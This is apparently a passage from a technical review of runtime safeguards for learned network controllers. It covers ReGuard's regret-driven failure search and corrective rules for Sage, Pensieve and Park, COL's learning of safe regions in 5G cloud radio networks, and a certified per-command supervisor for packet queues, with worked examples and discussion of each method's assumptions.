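A designer without a central controller could instead find where a learned controller does badly and correct it there. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) do this with a system called ReGuard in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*. One of the controllers they tested is Sage, a neural network that makes a congestion-control decision every 10 milliseconds. On a fast link with occasional packet loss, Sage treated the losses as congestion and achieved 94% less throughput than BBR, a conventional algorithm.

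A search for conditions that give the lowest performance would mostly find broken networks on which every controller fails. ReGuard searches for the largest regret, the difference between what the learned controller achieves and what was achievable under the same conditions:

R(e) = J(best reference, e) − J(learned controller, e)

Here e is a sequence of network conditions and J is the total score. For Sage, the score at each step is

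0.60 × rate + 0.25 × delay score − 0.15 × loss

The rate is the share of the link's capacity in use, and the delay score is the shortest possible round-trip time divided by the current one. Suppose a conventional algorithm uses 95% of a link with a delay score of 0.8, while Sage uses 20% with a delay score of 1, and losses are negligible. Their overall scores are 0.77 and 0.37, so the regret is 0.40. If the link is so bad that both use 5% of it with the same delay, the regret is zero and the search moves on.

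The search uses a second learning program to change the link's bandwidth, and in some tests its loss and delay, step by step. Sage and three conventional algorithms each run on their own copy of the same emulated link. The search program's reward increases as Sage falls further behind the best of the three. Operators can restrict the search to conditions that could occur in their network.

### From failures to a bounded nudge

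ReGuard then compares Sage's decisions with those of the algorithm that did best in each bad case. It labels each state in which Sage acted wrongly "back off" if Sage was too aggressive, "push harder" if it was too cautious, or "abstain" if the right direction is unclear.

Another program turns these labels into short rules. One of Sage's rules applies when packet loss has just risen into the highest 5% of values seen in normal traffic, the round-trip time is in the lowest quarter, and the delivery rate is in the lowest tenth. High loss with a short round trip suggests that the queue is not full, so the correction is to send faster. Other rules deal with slow recovery. In one test, after a link returned from 5 to 150 megabits per second, Sage took 1.85 seconds to allow more than 100 unacknowledged packets at a time, while BBR allowed more than 1,000 within 0.95 seconds.

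During operation, ReGuard checks the rules before each command takes effect. If a is Sage's proposed command and Δ is a fixed step, the command becomes:

- a, if the result is abstain
- a − Δ, but no lower than the legal minimum, if it is back off
- a + Δ, but no higher than the legal maximum, if it is push harder

With a legal range of 0.5 to 2 and a step of 0.2, "push harder" would change 0.6 to 0.8, but 1.9 only to 2. Because each correction is small, a mistaken rule can do only limited damage at each step, though it could keep pushing the same way for many steps.

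Unlike an EnvelopeTC envelope, this legal range contains every command that Sage can give, whatever the state of the network, so a command within it can still overload a link. The score also doesn't measure how fairly several senders share a link, which Hè and colleagues leave to future work. A nudge to send faster might therefore take capacity from other senders. A network operator could reduce this risk by also clipping the nudged rate to an envelope.

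### Bad conditions, ordinary conditions and overhead

Hè and colleagues also tested Pensieve, which chooses the quality of streamed video, and Park, which assigns jobs to servers. For these two, ReGuard excludes unsuitable choices and selects the remaining one that the learned controller ranks highest. In its worst failure, which was easy to recognise, Park sent 76.3% of jobs to one slow server, although at least one fast server was idle 98% of the time.

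The table gives results for the first set of rules, except in the last column, which covers all the sets. The gap is the difference between the learned controller and the best reference.

| Controller | Reduction of the gap in the worst conditions found | Reduction of the gap in ordinary conditions | Share of available decision time, without rules | Share of available decision time, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
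| Sage | 80.0% | 33.4% | 41.4% | 47.6–50.1% |
| Pensieve | 85.0% | 18.7% | 3.7% | 11.2–32.4% |
| Park | 79.1% | 36.1% | 2.0% | 1.9–6.5% |

Sage's gap in ordinary conditions was only 1.7%, so the rules improved its performance there by only about half a percentage point. More importantly, they did not make it worse, whereas retraining Sage on difficult conditions increased its gap in ordinary conditions by a factor of up to about 15.

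For Sage, the rules add between 0.6 and 0.9 milliseconds to a decision that already takes about 4.1 milliseconds. The total fits within the 10-millisecond interval, but the published times are averages, not worst cases.

The rules were less effective against some failures that other search methods had found. They removed at least 90% of Sage's gap in two such sets of conditions, but in another they removed only 22% of Pensieve's gap and 36% of Park's.

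Hè and colleagues then repeated the search against the protected controllers and added the new failures to the data. For Sage, the average gap in the conditions the search found fell from 63.8% to 15.3% after one round and 3.8% after two. A third round hardly changed it.

A theorem limits how far the search can fall short:

R(found) ≥ R(worst) − s − δ

Here s is the amount by which the search program falls short of its own best result, and δ is the amount by which the reference algorithms fall short of the best reference policy in the worst case. The theorem assumes that these errors are bounded but does not give their size. It also does not prove that the rules protect the controller. A search that finds only a 3.8% gap is good evidence of improvement, but the search program may have missed a worse failure.

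### Learning a safe range for a mobile network

EnvelopeTC can calculate its limits because the central controller has the links' capacities and the customers' contracts. In a mobile network, operators may not know in advance which settings are safe. Developers commonly train a controller offline or in simulation, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), and then let it adapt in the live network only under constraints and monitoring, but someone still has to find those constraints.

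*Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) presents COL, a method for learning which settings are safe. It applies to mobile networks in which software on shared servers processes the signals for several base stations. A setting, such as the processor time for one base station, counts as safe if the network meets its requirements with at least a chosen probability.

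COL first collects measurements from the network without changing anything. It combines them with a diagram that engineers who know the network drew to show which variables affect which others. This lets it estimate the effects of some changes that nobody has tried on purpose. The diagram for the test network had 220 variables and 367 connections.

It then tries new settings and gradually enlarges the region. A setting u belongs to the estimated safe region if

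m(u) − κ(u) ≥ 0.8

where m is the estimated probability of meeting the requirements, κ is a margin for uncertainty, and 0.8 is the required probability. If m is 0.95 and κ is 0.2, the result is 0.75 and the setting stays outside. Trials of similar settings might reduce κ to 0.1, which brings the result to 0.85 and the setting inside. For each trial, COL picks a setting inside the current region that offers the most information for its cost.

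### How safe the learned range is

Hammar and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability α, the estimated region contains only safe settings. They set α to 0.7 in the tests on their 5G network, so the proof allows up to a 30% chance that the region contains an unsafe setting. Even a safe setting may break the requirements one time in five.

The proof assumes that samples are independent and identically distributed, that measurement errors are bounded, and that the estimate's error satisfies a smoothness condition. The first assumption is hard to reconcile with a method that uses earlier results to choose the next trial. A second proof, that the estimates eventually become exact, also requires an unchanging network and unlimited trials of every setting. Hammar and colleagues suggest that setting α to 1 would prevent all unsafe trials but might slow learning. In their formula, however,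 this makes the margin κ infinite, so the region would be empty and learning could not proceed.

In a simple simulation with fixed conditions, COL made about six unsafe trials before its estimate settled, while two standard learning methods each made more than 60,000. Those methods were learning a complete controller instead of a region, so the comparison favours COL. When the load and the safe region changed over time, COL made about 20 unsafe trials and found a much smaller region.

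In the 5G network tests, COL needed fewer unsafe trials when the initial data covered more of a setting's range. The group had recorded 168 hours of measurements before the tests. These covered the full range of a setting that controls when phones move between base stations, and COL then found its safe values with almost no unsafe trials. For processor time, the recordings covered only 0.6 to 1 core of a permitted range of 0.3 to 3, and COL needed several unsafe trials to learn the rest.

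Each trial of processor time also took about five minutes, because the requirements had to hold for 20 measurements taken 15 seconds apart. A range learned this slowly suits conditions that last for hours, but if traffic changes within seconds, it may be out of date before COL has finished testing it. Hammar and colleagues propose using the region to limit learned controllers but have not yet tested one inside it.

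### Certifying each command for a packet queue

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks*, recalculate the range for every command. Their supervisor sits between any controller and the switch. At each step, the controller proposes how many packets to send or drop from each queue, and the supervisor applies the closest command within its limits.

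To keep a queue below a maximum Q, the command must remove at least

s ≥ q + A − Q

packets, where q is the largest number that could be waiting and A is the largest number that could arrive during the tick. If the measurement is old, the supervisor adds every packet that could have arrived since then and subtracts those the switch is certain to have removed. If commands take effect late, it does the same for the ticks until then.

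Suppose the maximum is 100, the last measurement was 60, up to 40 packets can arrive per tick, and the switch removes 30 per tick under earlier commands.

| Delay | Largest possible queue when the command takes effect | Packets the command must remove |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 |
| Measurement two ticks old | 80 | 20 |
| Measurement two ticks old, command two ticks late | 100 | 40 |

Delay narrows the controller's allowed range, as it did for the drone. Without delay, the controller can choose any command for this tick. With both delays, it has to remove 40 packets even if few have arrived. If the link can send only 35 per tick, the switch must drop at least five, and if dropping is forbidden, no command meets the limit.

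When no command is acceptable, the supervisor reports this and chooses a fallback by balancing how far it breaks the limits against how far it departs from the proposal. Designers have to give the limits enough weight, or a bad proposal could still influence the fallback. The supervisor also reports missing information and ticks in which more packets arrived than it had allowed for.

### What certification proves

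Bilal and colleagues prove that a queue which starts below its maximum stays there as long as every tick is certified. This requires that arrivals stay within the declared limit, that the estimate of the largest possible queue is valid, and that the switch delivers at least the assumed service. They also prove a limit on the long-run average queue, using a further rule that, once a queue passes a lower threshold, makes the switch remove more packets than can arrive.

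The guarantees extend to several switches if each gives the next an upper limit on its own outgoing traffic. If traffic travels in a loop, each switch's limit depends on the others', so one packet added to the assumed traffic must also come back round the loop as less than one packet. If it comes back as at most 0.8 of a packet, the additions shrink on each trip and total no more than five packets, including the first. At 1.1, they grow without end and the calculation gives no limit.

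The limit on arrivals is the assumption most likely to fail. The limit can come from a contract that the network enforces. Otherwise, engineers can estimate it from past traffic, for instance by adding a margin to a value that 99% of past ticks did not exceed. Without the margin, similar traffic would exceed the limit in about one tick in a hundred, or ten times a second with one-millisecond ticks, and the guarantee would lapse each time. A larger margin makes this rarer but leaves the learned controller less freedom.

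Bilal and colleagues tested the supervisor only in a Python simulator. It had little effect on a sensible controller and greatly reduced the delays caused by one that deliberately starved a queue. None of the three controllers compared was learned. A check took less than 0.04 milliseconds on average with up to 128 queues and 0.34 milliseconds with 512, about a third of a one-millisecond tick. These times exclude collecting measurements and carrying out the command. The proofs do not cover the software that performs the check, and nobody has measured how closely the service from a real switch matches what the proofs assume.
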